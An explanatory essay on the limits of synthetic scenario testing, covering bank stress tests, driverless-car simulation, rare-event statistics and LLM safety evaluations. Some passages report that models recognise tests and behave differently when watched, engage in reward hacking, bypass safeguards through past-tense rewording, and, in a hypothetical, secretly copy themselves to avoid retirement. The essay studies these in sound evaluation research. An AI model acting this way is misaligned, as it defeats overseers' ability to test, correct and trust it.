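# Can synthetic scenarios stand in for rare real-world failures in AI safety testing?

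## What a synthetic test is and what it would have to predict

To test a system's safety, engineers usually run it many times under the conditions in which people will use it, count the failures, and expect roughly the same rate later on. This works badly for the failures that matter most, such as the collapse of several large banks at once, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. Some of these are so rare that ordinary testing will probably never show one. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000. Others do so much harm that nobody can responsibly wait for enough cases to estimate a rate.

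Testers therefore invent the situation. A *synthetic scenario* is a test situation that people or software constructed and that never occurred in quite that form. It is useful to the extent that a system's behaviour in it predicts the system's behaviour in real situations. Evidence on this comes from banking, driverless cars and language models, and the tests are quite different in each field.

Bank regulators use a *stress test* to calculate how a bank's capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors have to) would fare in a specified economic crisis. For its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, assumed a severe global recession in which unemployment climbs to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* explains that, in this scenario, investors abruptly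 become unwilling to take risks and share prices drop by about 58%. The banks take no action during the test. Staff enter the scenario and each bank's data into the Federal Reserve's own models, which project losses, revenue and capital. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve announced that the 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion in total and their combined capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points, but every bank would stay above the required minimum.

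Developers of driverless cars use simulated roads as well as real ones. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports nearly 200 million miles of driving on real roads and billions in simulation. Its newest simulator generates both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change a scene by typing a description, and can put the car in front of a tornado or an elephant, events that Waymo calls "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality". Some scenes start from a recorded drive and change one thing, such as whether the car yielded or kept going. Others convert ordinary dashcam footage into the sensor data that a Waymo car would have received. Waymo rates the footage-based scenes as the most realistic, but it has the least footage of rare events like tornadoes.

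For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the scenario is text, often written by another language model. An *LLM-generated evaluation* is a test whose questions, situations, simulated users or simulated tools come from a large language model (LLM). A typical example is Petri, a testing kit that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A researcher describes what to investigate in a plain-language "seed instruction". An "auditor" model then makes a plan, simulates an environment and holds a conversation of many turns with the model under test. A "judge" model scores the transcript, and Anthropic says people review the most worrying ones. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seed instructions.

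*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a fully automated system of the same general kind, includes a scenario in which the model under test has to review the paperwork for a fictional building permit and prepare a status update. The summary in the file lists all inspections as passed. The underlying records, which the model can look up with a simulated tool, show that the fire-safety inspection still awaits a second visit and that no supervisor has confirmed the closeout. Another model plays the user and presses the model under test to finish the job.

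### How a test can mislead

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which test results match what later happens outside the test. Psychologists have long had a similar concern. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, a questionnaire about extraversion is of little use unless the people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way when observed. A bank stress test projects how much banks would lose if a particular recession happened. The Federal Reserve states that its scenarios "are not forecasts", so the 2026 test has not failed if unemployment stays low. If a similar recession does occur, the projections can be checked by seeing whether banks lose about as much as the models projected.

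A synthetic test can be wrong in two ways. *False confidence* occurs when a system passes the test but fails in reality. For example, a model might report the missing fire inspection in every simulated run, then tell a real permit office that the building has passed. A *false alarm* is a failure in the test that would not occur in reality. A simulated car might collide with a simulated truck because the truck's driver never brakes, though almost any real driver would. Engineers may then waste months on a problem that would not arise on real roads. False confidence is usually more dangerous because it leads people to put the failing system into use.

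A *base rate* is how often a situation or behaviour occurs in real use. Small base rates are easy to get wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (taking a shortcut that scores well in training but that the developers did not want). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations. After release they measured 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

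Finally, *evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to tell tests from *deployment* (the use of a released model by real users), which is separate from whether the model acts on what it recognises. The paper describes an early instance in which Claude 3 Opus, in the middle of a retrieval task, speculated that somebody had planted a piece of text as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention".

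### Three jobs for a scenario

People use invented scenarios for at least three purposes: to show that a failure is possible, to rank systems by safety, and to estimate how often a failure will occur. Each purpose requires different evidence, and a test can serve one well and another badly.

Showing that a failure is possible is the least demanding use of a synthetic test. As Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, one reproducible failure is enough to prove that a system can fail in that way, but no number of clean runs can rule it out. The scenario can be as far-fetched as the tester likes. If a model misreports the permit even once, its developers have learned something about the model, even if real permit files rarely contain contradictions.

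Ranking needs more, because the order of the models has to stay the same under other reasonable versions of the test. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a test with an auditor model and a judge model, much like Petri's, and sets out a "claim contract" for its results. The contract allows a tester to rank models by safety under one fixed configuration, with the same scenarios, auditor, judge and scoring rules. It rules out claims of universal safety, complete coverage of hazards, or fitness for deployment. Limiting the ranking to a fixed configuration is sensible, because in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), switching between multiple-choice and open-ended answers moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points and could reverse the order of the models. A ranking that depends on the answer format is a poor guide for a hospital or bank deciding which model to buy.

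Estimating frequency is harder again, and simple arithmetic shows why. The rate of failure in deployment is a sum over all the situations that arise:

rate of failure = Σ (how often the situation arises × how often the system fails in it)

A scenario test measures only the factor on the right, the failure rate within a given situation. Suppose that a model misreports the permit in 20% of simulated runs. If one real job in 10,000 involves contradictory records, this situation contributes 2 failures per 100,000 jobs. If one job in 100 does, it contributes 200. The test result is the same in both cases, so it can't predict the number of failures on its own. Rankings can also mislead. A model that does better on the exotic scenarios and slightly worse on the everyday ones may come first in the test but cause more failures in use, because everyday situations are more common.

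Williams and colleagues estimate how often a new model will misbehave by taking a representative sample of past conversations and having the model write the next reply. The sample reflects how often different situations occur, but situations too rare to appear in it contribute nothing to the estimate. Williams and colleagues therefore still see a role for traditional stress-testing, which puts models into situations that are very unlikely to occur in ordinary traffic. They score their forecasts separately on whether the forecasts missed any important type of misbehaviour, whether they got the direction of change right, and how close the predicted rates were. A forecast can correctly predict that a misbehaviour will become more common and still be wrong about the rate by a factor of ten.

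### What must hold between the test and the world

A synthetic test result carries over to the real world only if the testers chose the right scenario, the simulated world responds as the real one would, and the tested system behaves as it would outside the test. Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another.

Choosing the scenario depends partly on imagination. The recession in the Federal Reserve's 2026 test comes with falling interest rates on safe assets, so a bank vulnerable mainly to a sharp rise in rates could pass comfortably. The Federal Reserve nonetheless said the results confirmed that large banks are well positioned to weather "a severe recession". The test calculated the effects of only one severe recession, and extending the result to others requires judging that this one is hard enough and typical enough to represent them.

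The same step can be challenged in AI testing. Kaur states formally that a clean result on one set of inputs places no upper limit on the rate of harm in another set unless something links the two. All the harm could come from inputs that the test hardly covers but real users send constantly. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, and deliberate attackers may write prompts much more like those in the tests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

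Even the right scenario misleads if the simulated world responds unrealistically. For banks, the response comes from equations that turn 10% unemployment into unpaid credit-card bills. For cars, it comes from the simulated physics, sensor data and behaviour of other drivers. The first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require manufacturers' virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also supply track tests and real-world trials, and monitor their vehicles after release. For language models, the weak point is often the simulated tools. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their 21-fold prediction error on calculator hacking to differences between the test environment and the live product, and much less to changes in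 what users asked.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's behaviour on written questions carries over to *agents*, which are language models fitted with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. They compare two inputs. In the first, a test question, the model is told that a company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. The second is what a working agent might receive: messages from colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about the new model's release, the fire-safety policy, some chat about research papers, and a folder with instructions for updating models. Nobody asks the agent about copying itself, so it would have to work out on its own that it faced a choice.

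They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same kind of request as agents. They call this evidence preliminary, and they criticize questionnaires rather than multi-turn simulations with tools. Petri and similar systems address part of the criticism by letting the model act. These systems address less of it when the auditor writes a scenario in which every document bears on the moral dilemma.

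Language models add a difficulty that bank stress tests do not have, because a model may respond to signs in the scenario that somebody made it up. Bank managers can know about a stress test in advance. The Federal Reserve proposed its 2026 scenarios in October 2025, and its calculation started from the capital that banks held at the end of that year. But borrowers do not repay their mortgages because a regulator is running a model. In tests by Li and colleagues, all 12 language models distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. They describe how a model may behave well because it is under observation, which produces false confidence, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences, which produces a false alarm.

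It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work that found effects on safety-relevant behaviour, but their size and direction varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

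### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evaluation gap": performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. It adds that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in the tests. This is the broadest official statement of the problem. More than 100 experts helped prepare the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

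They give several reasons for the gap. Many tests do not measure what their names suggest. For instance, a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Models can also behave badly despite scoring well. Models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. In a medical study, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

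These examples support the claim unevenly. Researchers found the warm models' errors by experiment, so that case is evidence against the standard tests more than against testing in general. The medical study concerns real use, but Bengio and colleagues give the number of interactions without the number of unsafe answers. Their account therefore shows that a model can score highly and still fail, but not how large the gap is between test scores and performance in use. They also write that when a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) identifies no risks, the risks are not necessarily low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when the team has little access or few resources.

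## What statistics allows a small test to say about rare failures

A tester who runs a system 1,000 times without a failure has learned something about its failure rate, though less than people often assume. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean run became a real surprise, and by convention they draw the line at a 5% chance:

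(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A clean run of 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

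Kaur, who credits the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, applies it to public safety tests for language models. One of the best-known sets contains 520 harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful answers to them has a harm rate of at most 0.57%, or 1 in 174. The largest of the eight sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which lowers the bound to 0.14%, or 1,400 harmful answers per million such requests.

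Very rare failures require very large tests. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of a million conversations will miss it with probability (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it even once, testers need about 30 million conversations. A single failure in a test that large would still leave the rate very uncertain, because it is compatible with anything from about 1 in 5 million to 1 in 1.2 billion.

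Kaur calculates how often a faulty model would get through tests of various sizes without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

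Kaur disagrees with critics who conclude from figures like these that safety tests are close to worthless, and the top row shows why. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the lower rate is true, which is strong evidence for that rate. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean run is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so the developer learns almost nothing.

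One failure in 520 trials can favour either the higher or the lower of two possible failure rates, depending on what the rates are. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours 0.1%, and it is stronger evidence for that rate than a clean run would have been for 0.05%. If they are 1% and 0.5%, one failure favours 0.5%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times.

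All of this assumes independent trials, but test prompts rarely are. Testers tend to write many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose a tester has a language model write 25 variations on each of 200 seed instructions. With a correlation of just 0.1, the resulting 5,000 scenarios carry roughly as much information as 1,470 independent ones.

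When an expert attacker sends a model 100 prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last answer, Kaur counts one trial, not 100. That one trial can still provide strong evidence. If a method of attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would for a failure rate near 1 in 1,000. But if the method would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is safe. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a laboratory would have to try its attacks on a model known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report doing this.

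### Why driving more miles is not enough

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the rule of three requires 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

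That is the easy case, because it assumes a perfect record. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would sometimes kill people, and the developer would have to estimate how often. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of failures rather than the number of miles. With x failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. A 20% margin requires observing 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than people, the developer would need 11 billion miles. If the cars are only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion.

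More common events require fewer test miles. By the same method, a fleet could show that its rate of reported injuries is no worse than that of human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, and could show the same for reported crashes by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash. Road testing before release can therefore establish a good deal about ordinary collisions but very little about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, including simulation and scenario tests. Ten years later, Waymo's nearly 200 million miles on real roads would still fall short of the 275 million needed for deaths, even if no one had died.

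This deliberately simple calculation assumes a constant failure rate, though developers keep changing the software, and uses no information about the car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, a reliability researcher objected to leaving out everything else, because nobody would build such a vehicle without many precautions. The researcher thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Including that earlier confidence can considerably reduce the required mileage, but only to the extent that it was justified, which is often disputed for a new kind of system.

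### Testing the situation directly

Scenario tests avoid most of the waiting. For a single situation, the sum in the previous section reduces to one product:

P(failure) = P(situation) × P(failure given the situation)

Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million uses. Testers construct it 5,000 times, and the system fails 100 times, or 2% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall failure rate of 2 in 100 million uses. Observing 100 such failures in ordinary use would take about 5 billion uses. If the system had not failed in any of the 5,000 tests, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.06% on its failure rate in that situation, and so 6 in 10 billion overall.

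The 2% failure rate is fairly precise. With 100 failures, its margin of error is about a fifth, so the true figure probably lies between 1.6% and 2.4%. The estimate that the situation arises once in a million uses may be much less reliable. If it actually arises once in 100,000 uses, the overall failure rate is 2 in 10 million, ten times what was estimated, and another 50,000 scenario tests would not reveal the mistake.

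The base rate is also hard to measure when the situation is rare. If it occurs in one of every million records of ordinary use, a sample of a million records has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it entirely. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 100 million records. That may still be worthwhile, because searching old records is cheaper than running tests and puts nobody in danger. But where nobody has records of the situation, as with a new product, the base rate is largely a guess, and the final answer is no more reliable than that guess.

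Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the full sum over situations to compare scenario tests with ordinary mileage. They ask which would leave a car safer after the same number of trials. In their simplest model, the car has one fault, which causes a failure in a fraction q of the scenarios that it meets on the road. If testers run into the fault, they repair it completely. After t random trials, the chance that nobody has found it is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected failure rate that remains is

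q × (1 − q)ᵗ

With constructed scenarios, the q inside the brackets becomes d, the chance that a constructed test exposes the fault. If the fault could appear anywhere, as a flaw in the car's vision might, scenario testing is better exactly when d is greater than q. Strange or frightening scenarios therefore have no advantage unless they trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does.

If a fault appears in only one type of scenario, the better testing method depends on how common that type is in real driving. Suppose testers divide driving into 100 types and run 100 trials of each, for 10,000 in total. If the faulty type makes up 0.1% of real driving, 10,000 random trials would include it only about ten times, compared with 100 in the scenario tests. If it makes up 20%, random trials would include it about 2,000 times. When scenario trials are spread evenly, the two methods test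 the faulty type equally often if it makes up 1% of real driving, or one divided by the number of types. Scenario tests are therefore better for faults in rare situations, but can be worse for faults in common ones, which may do more damage in total.

Zhao and colleagues also draw a warning from a 1980 report by Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults in large IBM systems were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team can find and repair dozens of these and make the product hardly any safer. Mileage tests, by contrast, tend to find the faults that cause trouble every few years.

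This is a good argument against counting bugs, but it weakens as the number of copies of the product grows. When a million copies run at once, a 5,000-year bug causes about 200 failures a year. If each of those failures could kill someone, the developer would want to know about the bug, but mileage tests are very unlikely to find it.

The other factor in the product, the 2%, usually comes from a simulator, so it is subject to the *reality gap*, the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Zhao and colleagues split the disagreement between a simulated estimate and a real one into chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first of these.

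In their invented example, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 scenarios on real roads, or 3.4%, and in 45 of 2,000 comparable simulations, or 2.25%. The testers want to be 95% confident that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but they reach only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises that to 91%. They meet the target only after improving the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. They then run the improved simulator 50,000 times and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a margin of error of about 0.15 percentage points.

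That narrow margin describes only the simulator. The only real-world evidence is still the 500 road scenarios, which are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from roughly 1.8% to 5%. The check is even weaker for rare failures, because a real sample of 500 will usually contain none and so cannot distinguish a simulator that predicts 1 in 10,000 from one that predicts 1 in 10 million. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that trust in a simulator must then rest partly on the quality of its physical models and engineering.

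### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Scenario tests of this kind treat a situation as something that either arises or does not. Real traffic is messier, because danger builds up from many small movements by many vehicles. *Importance sampling* is a way of making such dangers common in a test without losing track of how rare they are in reality. Testers generate situations from a distorted distribution in which failures happen often, and then give each failure a weight:

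weight = (probability of the situation in ordinary use) ÷ (probability of the situation in the test)

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, and testers make it do so on half of their simulated trips. Each crash that follows a cut-in has a weight of 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1/5,000. If 1,000 trips include 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 1/5,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would give the same answer on average but would need about 100,000 trips to produce one crash.

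Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied this to whole streams of traffic. They built a simulation of normal traffic from recordings of real driving, then trained the surrounding cars by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to choose when to make a hostile move and which one. The rest of the time, those cars drive normally. Most moments on the road have no bearing on any crash and only add noise to the training, so the researchers discarded them. In one demonstration, this removed more than 99% of the data, and training succeeded where it had failed on the full set.

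On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 hostile runs, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two methods agreed, within the precision of the tests, on the overall crash rate and the rates of different types of crash. Reaching a set level of precision took 190 million runs in normal traffic and about 91,000 in hostile traffic. Feng and colleagues then put a real car on two test tracks and fed virtual traffic into its sensors. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that normal traffic would have needed more than 20 million runs on each. Nobody could carry out that many track runs to check the two track estimates, so trust in them rests mainly on the agreement in simulation.

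A test can produce more crashes without being more accurate. In one variant, the researchers let the hostile drivers generate their own training data as they learned. The number of crashes during training rose sharply, but the finished test underestimated the true crash rate. The estimate is guaranteed to be correct on average only if the hostile traffic has some chance of producing every situation in which a crash could happen. If the hostile cars learn to cut in and never brake suddenly, the estimate leaves out crashes caused by sudden braking.

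The weights also depend on the model of normal traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the recordings suggest, the estimate for those crashes is half what it should be. The tests varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving out weather, roadworks and other sources of danger. Feng and colleagues say that including these would require collecting large amounts of new data.

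Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling on language models. A model can answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random. They tested the open model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When it answered each request once, choosing its most likely words, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

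Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers create a less safe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from this version and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of the question, because even an innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

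The twin requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers usually lack. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event without that access, by working in stages. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer, they send it a batch of prompts, keep the ones with the longest answers, generate new prompts near these, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, four stages reach an event with a probability of 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. They made estimates for 12 models, in some cases with as few as 200 prompts.

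The prompts are strings of word fragments that a formula generates from random numbers. This gives every prompt a known probability, which the method needs, but people do not write to chatbots this way. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The same caution applies to any accelerated test. Clever sampling can accurately measure a tiny probability, but only under a particular distribution of situations, and it does not make that distribution realistic.

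### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, ask whether a small test without failures can still show how close a model is to failing. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. One query might have a probability of one in a billion and another one in a thousand. Both will normally produce a harmless answer in a test, but the second is a million times more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour.

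As more people use a model, somebody will eventually send a query that is riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues try to predict how risky. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so any forecast made on this scale converts back into a valid probability. A straight line drawn through the raw probabilities could exceed 100%.

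Now let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)), where μ sets its position and β its spread. Far out in the tail, the inner exponential is tiny, so S(ψ) is approximately exp(−(ψ − μ)/β). Its logarithm is then approximately −ψ/β + μ/β, a straight line in ψ.

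Jones and colleagues give a looser argument for choosing the Gumbel type over the other two. They reason by analogy with the training of language models, where a similar double logarithm improves steadily as developers use more computing power. Their main support is that the line fits the data reasonably well.

To make a forecast, they take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a and b by ordinary least squares, the standard way of drawing the best line through a set of points. They then extend the line. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition, S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n. Substituting this into the straight line gives

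−log n = a × Q(n) + b

and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The last step converts the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The published paper has log n − b where this derivation gives log n + b. The minus sign is presumably a misprint, since it does not follow from the line before it and would produce absurd forecasts.

An example with round numbers shows how the method works. Suppose that the riskiest 1% of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). For simplicity, draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten. That gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5, and the following forecasts:

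| Riskiest queries | Score ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | forecast |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of p shrinks by the same proportion. In this example it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67, then to 1.78. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and probably saw no failure would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the bad behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

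The forecast is also sensitive to individual measurements. If the riskiest 0.1% in the example had measured 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would fall from 0.017 to 0.003. A threefold difference in one measurement changes the forecast nearly sixfold, and the gap widens with further extrapolation. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that, with only ten points, the result depends on which queries happened to be in the test.

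The researchers tested the method in two settings. In the first, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, designed to draw out dangerous information. They divided the queries into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and large deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, made forecasts from the small sets, and checked them against the large ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

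*Worst-query risk* is the elicitation probability of the single riskiest query in the large set. Across all test sizes, the forecast of this risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

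A factor of ten is a lenient target, and some errors were much larger. The average error in worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. In absolute terms, the errors averaged less than two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. The method can therefore often distinguish a model that is close to failing from one that isn't, but a developer should not rely on it to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 20,000.

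In most of these experiments, the researchers also used a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword. They could calculate this in a single step instead of sampling many answers and judging each. A smaller experiment used sampled answers, which came closer to what a developer would care about. When no query in the small set produced the behaviour more than half the time but some query in the large set did, the forecasts correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

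Worst-query risk also misses the danger that adds up across many queries. If 100,000 people each send a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets the bad answer. Jones and colleagues forecast this *aggregate risk* separately. With tests of 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

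The second setting involved no attackers. A language model wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company might use to turn a general model into a sales or medical assistant. The researchers then gave the model under test multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how likely the model was to choose the bad option under the riskiest instructions, and their forecasts were off by about 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it has to act.

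In both settings, "deployment" meant more queries from the same generator. The small and large sets differed only in size, so the results are good evidence that one can extrapolate from a small sample to one about 100 times as large from the same source. They are no evidence that synthetic queries resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could instead draw the test queries from past conversations or a small trial release. The forecast would then cover rare answers to the kinds of questions people already ask, but it would still miss attackers who change their approach after a refusal and users who give a more capable model work that nobody had tried.

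## The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed before they failed

The forecasts in the last section were tested only on more queries from the same generator. A financial regulator's stress test occasionally faces a harder check, when a crisis like the one it describes happens. The clearest example is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies. Their regulator published every equation in the test, and *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) compares the test's predictions with the housing crash that ruined both companies.

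Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from the lenders that make them, bundle the loans into securities, and promise to cover investors' losses if borrowers default. In return they collect an annual fee, which was about 0.2% of the loan in the 2000s. They also keep some mortgages as investments. By June 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Investors generally assumed that the government would rescue the two companies if necessary, although it had not formally promised to.

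In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies and told it to set their capital requirements with a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to write the rules. The test came into force in the third quarter of 2002, alongside a simpler minimum of 2.5% of a company's assets plus 0.45% of the loans it guaranteed.

### How OFHEO built the test

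OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2001) describes the stress test. Every quarter, OFHEO entered each company's loans, debts and other contracts into a computer model and simulated ten bad years. The company had to hold enough capital to stay solvent throughout, plus another 30% to cover bad management and operating failures. Suppose a company started with $10 billion in capital and had $1 billion left in its worst month. It needed $9 billion to survive, so the requirement was 1.3 × 9, or $11.7 billion.

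Congress had specified two interest-rate paths in the 1992 law. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 75% during the first year on one path and fell by half on the other. Both changes were generally capped at six percentage points, according to OFHEO. Rates then stayed at the new level for nine years, and the path that required more capital determined the result.

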